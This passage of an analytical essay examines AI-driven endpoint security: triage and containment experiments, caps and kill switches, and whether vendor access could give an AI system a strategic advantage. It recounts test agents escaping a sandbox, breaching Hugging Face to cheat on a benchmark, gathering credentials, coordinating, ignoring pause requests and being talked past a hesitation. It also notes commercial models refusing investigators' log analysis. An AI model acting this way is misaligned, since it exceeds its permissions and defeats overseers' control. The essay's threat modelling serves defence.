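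These were email filters, so the harm was mostly delay. Ordinary rules can fail in the same way. Exchange Online quarantined legitimate emails again in February 2026, and in *EX1227432*, a notice to customers, Microsoft blamed an updated rule about web addresses. Sharing alone therefore doesn't make a model more dangerous than a rule. The difference is that engineers can read a rule and see what it will match.

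### What experiments on AI triage have found

Published accuracy figures for AI triage vary widely. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one test and 34 of 35 in another. But the second test contained only five real attacks, and GPT-5 missed one of them.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) set AI agents a harder task in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network under attack and gave the agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. An agent saw one alert at a time and had to search the records for evidence before closing the alert or passing it to an analyst.

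Researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's work, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One design made a few searches and answered. Others searched for longer, took a majority vote of three investigations, or reviewed their own answers. The designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, and the simplest did best.

The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, but 30.3% when at least one returned records. Self-review added errors in one design, where it corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 right ones to wrong.

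Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system required stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. With the same model, it missed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but sent analysts 18.4% of all alerts instead of 8.5% to 14%.

Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the error rates don't describe current products. The comparison between designs is more useful. Replacing the model could undo the gain, so a vendor can't assume that a safe design will stay safe with a different model. Five other models in the improved system scored between 0.098 and 0.952 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines missed attacks with false alarms, and a small model beat two that were many times larger.

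### What happens when agents can act

A wrong verdict in triage wastes an analyst's time or hides an attack. When an agent can also act, a wrong verdict can lead it to cut off a healthy machine. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested agents built on four models in a simulated company under attack. In each of 40 incidents, an intruder sent a deceptive email, stole a password and moved towards the company's data. The agent had 15 steps to search logs, read emails, isolate machines, block web domains or reset user accounts.

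| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with at least one wrong action | Wrong action, as a share of incidents in which it acted | Average step of first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 10.6 |

Whenever the models acted, they had identified the real threat. Their mistake was to act against harmless targets as well. Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 better calibrated than GPT-5.2 because it waited longer and made a wrong move in fewer incidents. But the fourth column, calculated from the two before it, suggests that Claude was mainly less willing to act. When it acted, it hit a harmless target about as often as DeepSeek and Gemini did.

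The test was harsh in some ways, because every incident contained planted text meant to mislead the agent, and the instructions listed all the containment tools, which may have encouraged their use. Barnes didn't test human analysts on the same incidents, and all four models now have stronger successors. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that diagnoses an incident accurately will also act safely.

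Canale compared automatic containment with human review in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems.

| | Automatic containment | A person reviews every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 6 | 76 |

Automation was three times as fast, but it contained about half as many attacks. Two of the 16 actions it took each day affected harmless activity that resembled an attack.

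In a real company the proportion of wrong actions could be much higher, because Canale's simulated company is attacked dozens of times a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would make about one correct containment a week and 14 wrong ones. A vendor would respond by requiring more evidence before the system acts, which would also let more attacks through. Because precision depends on how often a customer is attacked, a figure such as Microsoft's "99% or higher" may not hold for a particular customer, even if it is right on average.

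### Scattered errors and simultaneous errors

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Suppose a vendor's AI makes about one containment decision a month for each of 10 million machines, or 120 million a year. If 0.01% of those decisions wrongly contain a machine, that is 12,000 mistakes a year, or about 33 a day across all customers. If the mistakes were spread out, most organisations would see one occasionally, and their help desks could deal with it.

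Now suppose the vendor updates the model, and the new version misclassifies a program found on 20% of the machines. The new version cuts off 2 million machines at about the same time, as many as the scattered errors would affect in 167 years. More than 98% of the model's decisions that year would still be correct.

A cap that lets the AI contain at most 1% of machines per hour is useful only if somebody is watching and can stop the model. The cap would limit the first hour to 100,000 machines. If the vendor took 78 minutes to react, as CrowdStrike did in July 2024, about 130,000 machines would lose their connection. If nobody reacted for eight hours overnight, 800,000 would, and after 20 hours the cap would have made no difference.

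How the vendor applies the cap also matters. A limit of 100,000 machines an hour across all customers would still let the AI disconnect every computer at a hospital chain with 50,000. A limit of 1% of each customer's machines would prevent that and also keep the total to 100,000. Very small customers need a fixed number instead, because 1% of 40 laptops is less than one.

### The case for letting the model act

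Human review also has a drawback, because attacks continue while people read. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in February that AI-enabled attacks had risen by 89%. The human reviewers in Canale's simulation took about as long to contain an attack as the average breakout time for criminal intruders, which is 29 minutes. If real analysts are about that fast, they will often contain an attack just after the intruder has moved to other systems.

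CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in September that attacks by AI agents leave "no time at all" for defenders, according to Alspach. His example was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents running on OpenAI's models. Security tools there recorded the activity but didn't raise enough alarms for anyone to page the administrators. Kurtz was launching CrowdStrike's SafeMind in the same speech, so the claim helped to sell it. The example is better evidence for automating triage than for automating containment, because people never got the chance to decide whether to contain the attack.

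The number of alerts is also a problem. Large security teams often receive tens of thousands a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage by several cooperating agents. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike's threat hunters now get 2.5 times as many leads triggered by AI agents as by people. A person who has to approve hundreds of containments a day may stop reading them carefully, and their approval would then offer little protection.

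Scattered mistakes do little harm compared with the serious attacks that containment stops. In the example above, if each of the 12,000 wrong containments lasts an hour, they add up to 12,000 lost machine-hours a year. A ransomware attack that disables 5,000 machines for two days loses 240,000 machine-hours, so preventing one would offset 20 years of scattered errors.

Even the simultaneous error might be tolerable if the vendor could reverse it quickly. Cutting off 2 million machines for an hour loses 2 million machine-hours, about as many as eight of these ransomware attacks. If recovery took two days, the loss would equal about 400 attacks. The case for automation therefore depends heavily on how fast a vendor can reconnect machines. These figures also count all machines equally, although some matter more than others in a hospital.

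Agents may also make fewer simultaneous errors than a global rule would. McAfee's definition file misidentified svchost.exe as malware on every machine with the vulnerable set-up. An agent that investigates each case reads the customer's records, and may find at one company that an unfamiliar program belongs to the finance department.

Data from Tsegai and colleagues give this argument some support. Their five designs used the same model and could search the same records, but when one design missed an attack, another usually caught it. Still, all five missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts. If their mistakes had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine, so the errors were partly shared. A vendor's customers would normally use the same design as well as the same model, so their errors would probably overlap more.

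The argument is much weaker for a classifier on the machine, which gives the same file the same score at every customer. Moving a decision from a classifier to an agent that investigates could reduce correlated failure, as long as the agent doesn't rely mainly on the classifier's score.

### Limits on what the model can do

An action cap does little harm while attacks are small, but it becomes harmful when ransomware has already reached 30% of a company's machines and the AI may contain only 1% an hour. A person on call should be able to raise the cap for that customer alone.

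Some machines should be exempt from automatic containment. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a security agent, gives the example of a company's only working DNS server, which translates names into network addresses. Isolating it could stop thousands of healthy machines from working. The agent first tests each containment in a simulated copy of the network to look for such effects. The simulation can miss a dependency that nobody recorded, so a list of exempt machines is still necessary. Intruders would benefit from reaching those machines, so the company needs people who can respond there at any hour.

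The more harm an action could do, the more evidence an agent should need before taking it. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal that adapts safety rules from self-driving cars, describes an agent that mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware because a server is renaming files in bulk. The agent isolates the server, which takes down a service that customers use. The proposal would require two independent signs of ransomware before containment, and would reduce the agent's authority whenever it lacks information about planned changes. After repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical machine, the agent would lose its authority to act on machines of that kind.

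The two signs have to be independent. Fast renaming and heavy disk use would both appear in a migration, so together they prove little more than either does alone. A better second sign would be something unrelated to disk activity, such as a login from an unfamiliar country just before the renaming began.

Vendors should stage model updates as they stage content updates. They can first run the new model in audit mode, as Microsoft does with new detectors, and compare its decisions with the old model's. In the example of the misjudged program, this would reveal 2 million proposed containments before any machine lost its connection. The comparison should include unfamiliar software and kinds of attack that the developers kept out of training, because these produced the worst failures in Canale's experiments.

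Automatic actions should also be reversible. SENTINEL-RL lets its agent act alone only when an action can be undone, such as ending a login session, and requires a person's approval to wipe data. The agent must also supply a script that reverses each action. But the same model produces the action and the script, so a misunderstanding could make both wrong. It would be safer to permit only a short list of actions, with reversals prepared and tested in advance. Defender's deleted shortcuts show that even a small change can be hard to undo.

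Limits on a model have to work even when the model misjudges its own reliability. In one of Canale's tests, a triage model could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. After training, some models stated 0.9 for every answer, so the rule stopped nothing. A separate rule worked better because ordinary code sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, without asking the model. In the first three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached people this way or by a similar direct route, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. In three new periods it lost four of 23, still a smaller share than the 12 of 39 it had lost in an earlier test without these safeguards.

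The same principle applies to containment. The service that passes commands to sensors can count them, check them against the list of protected machines and refuse any over the cap, using simple code that the model can't change. An administrator should be able to use that service to withdraw the model's permission to act, even if the model isn't responding.

After new actions are stopped, somebody still has to release the machines already cut off. McAfee's management tool failed at this stage. In February 2026, a fault in Microsoft's unblocking process delayed the release of the wrongly quarantined emails, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. Vendors and customers should practise mass releases, including when the vendor's cloud is unavailable and staff have to reconnect machines locally.

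Customers also need some protection while the model is off. If stopping it ended all automatic response, administrators would hesitate to stop it during a failure, and an intruder who triggered the stop would disable automatic defenses across the whole company. Simple rules that block known malware should keep running, and people should decide on containment until the vendor has fixed the model.

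## Whether this reach could give an AI system a strategic advantage

Endpoint security software would give an AI system a strategic advantage if the system could use it to gain lasting power over organisations that tried to resist. Causing damage isn't enough for this. For example, the CrowdStrike update of July 2024 disabled millions of machines without giving anyone control of them.

For an AI system to gain power this way, five things would all have to be true:

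- A model has authority to act on machines, because someone granted it or because the model took it.
- That authority covers many customers.
- The model can exceed the limits on what it may do.
- People can't withdraw the authority in time.
- The effect outlasts their attempts to undo it.

Splitting the argument into five conditions can make the conclusion look too unlikely. The percentages used here to show this are invented, since nobody has good estimates. If each condition had a 30% chance of holding and all were independent, the chance of all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. But the conditions aren't independent. A model that took over the service that passes commands to sensors would gain authority over many customers and escape its limits in a single step, and it could then obstruct the people trying to shut it out. If the first three conditions made each of the last two 80% likely,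 the chance of all five would be 0.3³ × 0.8², or about 1.7%, which is about seven times as high.

### Access and who directs it

Some Microsoft and CrowdStrike products already let models restrict a machine's network connections without a person's approval. This mostly lets the models interrupt operations. Permission to run scripts would bring them much closer to controlling a machine.

The US government has publicly described what a hostile party could do with a security vendor's access. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus and other security software in the United States. In its *Final Determination* (2024), the Department of Commerce considered whether someone could use Kaspersky's products "strategically to cause harm", not how well they catch viruses. The department thought the Russian government could use Kaspersky's access to read files, send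 data to Russia, install malicious software, or hold back detection updates from chosen customers. Kaspersky could also tell Russian hackers which machines ran vulnerable programs, without attacking those machines itself.

Withheld protection is probably the hardest of these to notice, because nothing unusual happens on the machine. An AI system that sorted alerts or wrote detection rules could similarly leave out some alerts or rules, and a cap on the number of machines it may isolate would not prevent that.

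Kaspersky's access was normal for the industry. US intelligence officials acknowledged in a 2017 memo that all antivirus software has "persistent, invasive access" to customers' data (quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *2017 ODNI Memo on Kaspersky Labs*, 2024). Kaspersky stood out because Russian law obliges it to help the country's security service. The comparable worry about an AI system is that nobody can yet be sure which goals a model will pursue once it has the access.

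The published determination is based on what Kaspersky could do with its access and doesn't describe any case in which the company misused it. The ban is therefore good evidence of how seriously one government took privileged access, but it does little to show that anyone had abused it.

Kaspersky's next step better illustrates the access itself. The American company Pango had agreed to take over its roughly 1 million US antivirus customers, according to Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024). On 19 September 2024 Kaspersky sent these customers an update that replaced its software with Pango's product, UltraAV. "They had total control of your machine," Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, commented in SecurityWeek. SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines* reports that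 Kaspersky had begun notifying customers two weeks earlier. Several customers said they had received no notice, and some had trouble removing UltraAV.

Kaspersky replaced one whole program with another on about a million machines, and the machines kept working. This shows how much a vendor can do through its update channel, which the July 2024 failure couldn't have shown. However, Kaspersky's managers chose to make the swap and had weeks to prepare, and customers complained publicly as soon as they saw the new program, so we can learn little from it about whether a model could gain control of an update channel.

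### Many installations, few victims

Access to many organisations doesn't automatically give power over them. SolarWinds sells Orion, which organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service had broken into SolarWinds by early 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the US government's auditor. The intruders inserted hidden code into Orion while SolarWinds' systems were building it, and SolarWinds sent the altered software to customers in releases between March and June 2020. The intruders left the stored source code unchanged, so an engineer who read it would have found nothing wrong.

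Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an altered version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the hidden code couldn't contact the intruders. In the company's sample of network records, very few of the remaining customers' servers had any contact with the intruders' systems. SolarWinds had an interest in reporting a small number, though it says that US government estimates agree with its own.

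The ratio of 180 downloads to one victim is partly evidence that access is hard to convert into control, since keeping a server off the internet did protect it. But the ratio also depends on how many victims the intruders wanted. They were spies and seem to have picked their victims, and each extra one would have raised the risk of discovery and needed people to work on it. The published figures don't separate the effect of customers' protection from that of the intruders' choices.

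An AI system would face the same risk of discovery but perhaps less of a staff shortage. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by AI agents over four and a half days, according to the company's later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of more than 160 actions an hour.

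Compromising a small number of victims can also be enough to gain a strategic advantage. The SolarWinds intruders' victims included nine US federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*. A vendor's share of all machines is the right starting point for estimating disruption, but whose machines they are may matter more for strategic advantage.

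### Agents that exceeded their limits

OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It was testing them on ExploitGym, which requires agents to find and exploit software flaws, and it ran them on isolated virtual computers with fewer safeguards than its public products have. An unreleased research model was behind most of the activity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got onto the internet through flaws in an internal service, then searched other companies' systems for the test's answers.

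The agents were cheating on a test and showed no sign of wanting power. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI had "not gone rogue". Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the test would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing.

That is reassuring about the agents' motives, but some of them stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. A system that doesn't pursue power for its own sake can still gather it if access helps with its assigned task.

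Impossible tasks made this worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Security work includes many such tasks. For example, an agent investigating how an intruder got in may be searching records that don't contain the answer, and it would be dangerous if it responded by seeking wider access.

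The incident also bears on whether authority over single customers could add up to authority over many. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work separately, but they left messages for each other in the shared internal service, asked for help and divided up the work. A security vendor may run thousands of copies of one model, each with authority over one customer, and the copies probably share some infrastructure too. If they can communicate, restricting each copy to one customer separates them less than it seems to. But OpenAI's agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and in some cases refused to take part because they recognised that the activity was wrong.

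OpenAI had tested the isolation before relying on it, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Simple code outside the model is still the best place to enforce a limit on containments, but the escape is a reason to assume that such code has flaws too. The Department of Commerce rejected Kaspersky's internal data policies as a safeguard because of a different weakness: Kaspersky's leaders could change them at will. A limit on an AI system has the same weakness if the system can change it or persuade someone else to.

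Safeguards made a large difference. When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Whether that is enough depends on how often the model runs. Suppose an agent without safeguards tries to exceed its permissions in one investigation out of 100, and safeguards reduce this to one in 10,000. A vendor whose agents carry out 100,000 investigations a day would still face ten attempts. Most would presumably fail, but the vendor would need to catch the rest.

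### Whether people can revoke access in time

OpenAI owned the computers its agents ran on and could have turned them off at any moment, but it took more than seven weeks to find out that it needed to.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent gets internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected service; agents regain internet access |
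| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and spread |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the company had missed several warnings. On 8 July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and removed the exposed passwords, but the agents found another way out the same day.

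OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so they may be less effective at catching new kinds of behaviour.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed days. It might not be quick enough for endpoint security, because a bad CrowdStrike update could crash about 3.3 million machines in half an hour at the average rate of the July 2024 outage. Human response has to be combined with limits that work automatically.

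Governments act far more slowly. The US Justice Department asked for a review of Kaspersky in August 2021, and the ban came almost three years later. Even then, Kaspersky could keep updating its software on American machines until 29 September 2024, over three months after the decision. An immediate cut-off would have left customers without new protection, so the government let a vendor it considered an unacceptable risk keep its access during that period.

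The same problem would arise with an AI system that had become a company's main defence. If turning it off left 50,000 machines open to attack, administrators might hesitate long enough that the system wouldn't have to resist shutdown.

### Whether the effect would last

The effects at Hugging Face were short-lived, as far as anyone knows. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected computers, replaced the stolen passwords and found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Its later timeline adds that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test. OpenAI quarantined the research model.

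SolarWinds is a worse precedent. Agencies were still removing the intruders six months after the breach was discovered, according to a statement by House Oversight Democrats (2022), who feared that some of the intruders' access remained undetected. The government's auditor found that agencies had often shared information slowly and that some had kept too few records for a full investigation.

Discovery cost the spies their access, but the intelligence service that employed them carried on. A model inside a security vendor would lack that advantage. It runs on computers that belong to the vendor or an AI company, and turning them off would end its use of the access unless it had copied itself elsewhere or had people working for it. It might leave behind hidden changes or stolen secrets, but somebody would have to be able to exploit them. Neither the SolarWinds nor the Hugging Face case shows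 an AI system keeping power after discovery, so this condition has the least evidence behind it. A brief disruption could still have permanent consequences, for example if it helped one side in a war.

Recovering from a compromise of a security vendor would be harder because companies also rely on these vendors to investigate breaches. SolarWinds hired CrowdStrike to help with its investigation and installed CrowdStrike's Falcon software to monitor its systems. OpenAI also used CrowdStrike to check its findings about Hugging Face. If the intruder were in Falcon itself, investigators would have to work without one of their usual tools and the experts behind it, while thousands of other customers also looked for help.

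### Supervision of suppliers to finance

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK have begun to supervise technology companies that many banks and insurers depend on. The regulators' powers cover Microsoft but apparently no specialist endpoint vendor.

In November 2025, EU supervisors designated 19 companies as critical technology providers to the financial sector under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names eight of them, including Microsoft but not CrowdStrike. The law firm TLT, in *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, describes the list as big cloud companies, data centre operators, telecommunications providers and financial technology firms, which doesn't suggest that a company like CrowdStrike is on it.

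The UK list is shorter. Regulators there have overseen Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle since 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Microsoft is the only large endpoint security vendor among the four. A British bank that replaced Defender with Falcon would have moved its endpoint security from a designated supplier to one outside that first group. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects further designations, so this could change. UK and EU regulators agreed in January to coordinate their oversight, as Insurance Journal reported in *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

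Designation lets EU supervisors examine a company's risk management, security, incident reporting and subcontracting, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025). Those powers look broad enough for a supervisor to ask Microsoft how many machines its AI is allowed to contain without a person's approval. Designation doesn't limit how many banks may use one supplier. Hospitals and airlines, which suffered heavily in July 2024, would benefit only indirectly, because both sets of rules are about finance.

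AI companies may come under supervision before the specialist security vendors do. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers could face direct oversight under DORA. Supervisors could then question the company that built a model, but perhaps not the security vendor that decides what the model may do to a bank's computers.

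ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that supervisors based the EU's designations partly on registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. Supervisors could probably use those registers to count how many banks depend on each endpoint vendor, which outsiders can only guess at from revenue. Publishing the totals, even without the banks' names, would show whether the endpoint security market is more concentrated in finance than overall.

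### Privileged access as a shortcut

Someone who thinks this reach is dangerous could argue that an AI system seeking power over many organisations would normally have to break into them one by one, stay hidden and learn which machines matter, whereas endpoint security vendors already have equivalent access with their customers' permission. Their sensors are installed, resist removal and report what each machine is running, and nobody is surprised when they read a file or stop a program. The SolarWinds intruders needed at least 14 months to get from their break-in to their first altered release. On this argument, a model working inside a vendor would start close to the position they had reached by then. It might also be able to shut down competing AI agents, since vendors now sell tools that do this.

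The Hugging Face case supports this argument in that the agents gathered access because it was useful. But it also weakens the argument, because the agents started with no privileges at Hugging Face and, within about two days of getting into its servers, had administrator-level access to several groups of them. If outsiders can do that, a capable model may gain less from starting with privileged access than the argument assumes. That access would matter most for reaching thousands of organisations at once, which the Hugging Face case did not test.

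This position would be much stronger if a vendor let a model send commands or release updates to all its customers without an independent check, or if testers found that an agent working for one customer could reach another customer's machines. It would be weaker if outside testers took full control of a vendor's AI agent and still couldn't get a forbidden command to the sensors. Evidence that models stop and report when a security task is impossible would also count against it.

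### Divided authority, mixed vendors and recovery

One reason to doubt that this reach would give an AI system a strategic advantage is that the system would have to defeat several parties. The vendor can cut off its model, the customer can remove the sensor, and the company that supplies the model can stop running it. No vendor covers everyone, so organisations that use other products would keep working and could help the rest. People also recover, as they did after the July 2024 failure and at Hugging Face. On this view, an AI system could cause severe short-term disruption but would struggle to turn it into control.

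I find this convincing for accidents and less so for a capable opponent.

The best recovery figures come from the July 2024 outage, when nobody was obstructing repairs. The SolarWinds attackers tried to stay hidden, and removing them took months. Authority is also less divided among companies than it looks. Microsoft supplies Windows, Defender, much of the cloud and the tool for repairing machines that won't start. Rival security products may rely on models from the same AI company, so an organisation that changed vendors might still depend on the same model.

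Figures on vendors' shares within hospitals, banks and government could strengthen or weaken this position. So could a realistic exercise in which a large company tried to remove its endpoint security software while a test team used that software to resist. If the company succeeded within a day without the vendor's help, there would be good reason to expect disruption to stay temporary, but not if it needed the vendor's cloud or the sensor's own uninstall command.

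### AI-run defence as a barrier

Supporters of AI in security products can argue that it would help protect against a hostile AI system, which needs computers to run on and passwords to steal. Endpoint security software guards a great many of both. They can add that attackers will have capable AI whether or not defenders use it, so restricting defensive AI would mainly slow down the defenders. At Hugging Face, a language model that sorted security alerts helped reveal the intrusion. Other AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that the company says would usually take days.

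The barrier was only partly effective, however. The intruding agents spread through several internal systems over a weekend before Hugging Face responded. The company's investigators also found that commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records, because the models' safety rules couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers. A defence that depends on a hosted model could fail in the same way during an attack.

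A defending agent might also be open to persuasion. OpenAI found that its agents didn't always distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. If attackers and defenders run on similar models, they may share this weakness.

Trials that set AI defenders against AI attackers would therefore be most informative if some used the same model on both sides. It would strongly support this position if defenders usually caught attackers before they gained administrator rights, without disconnecting many healthy machines, and greatly weaken it if attackers could regularly persuade defenders to stand down.

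If AI-run defence succeeds, the incentive to take it over would also grow, because an AI system would gain more from a defence that protects more machines. Vendors can reduce this conflict between protection and risk by separating the detection of attacks from the response to them. The model that helped to find the intruders at Hugging Face only had to read security records. A model with that permission alone can't disconnect or change a machine, but it can still miss an attack or hide one, and someone else has to act on its warnings in time.
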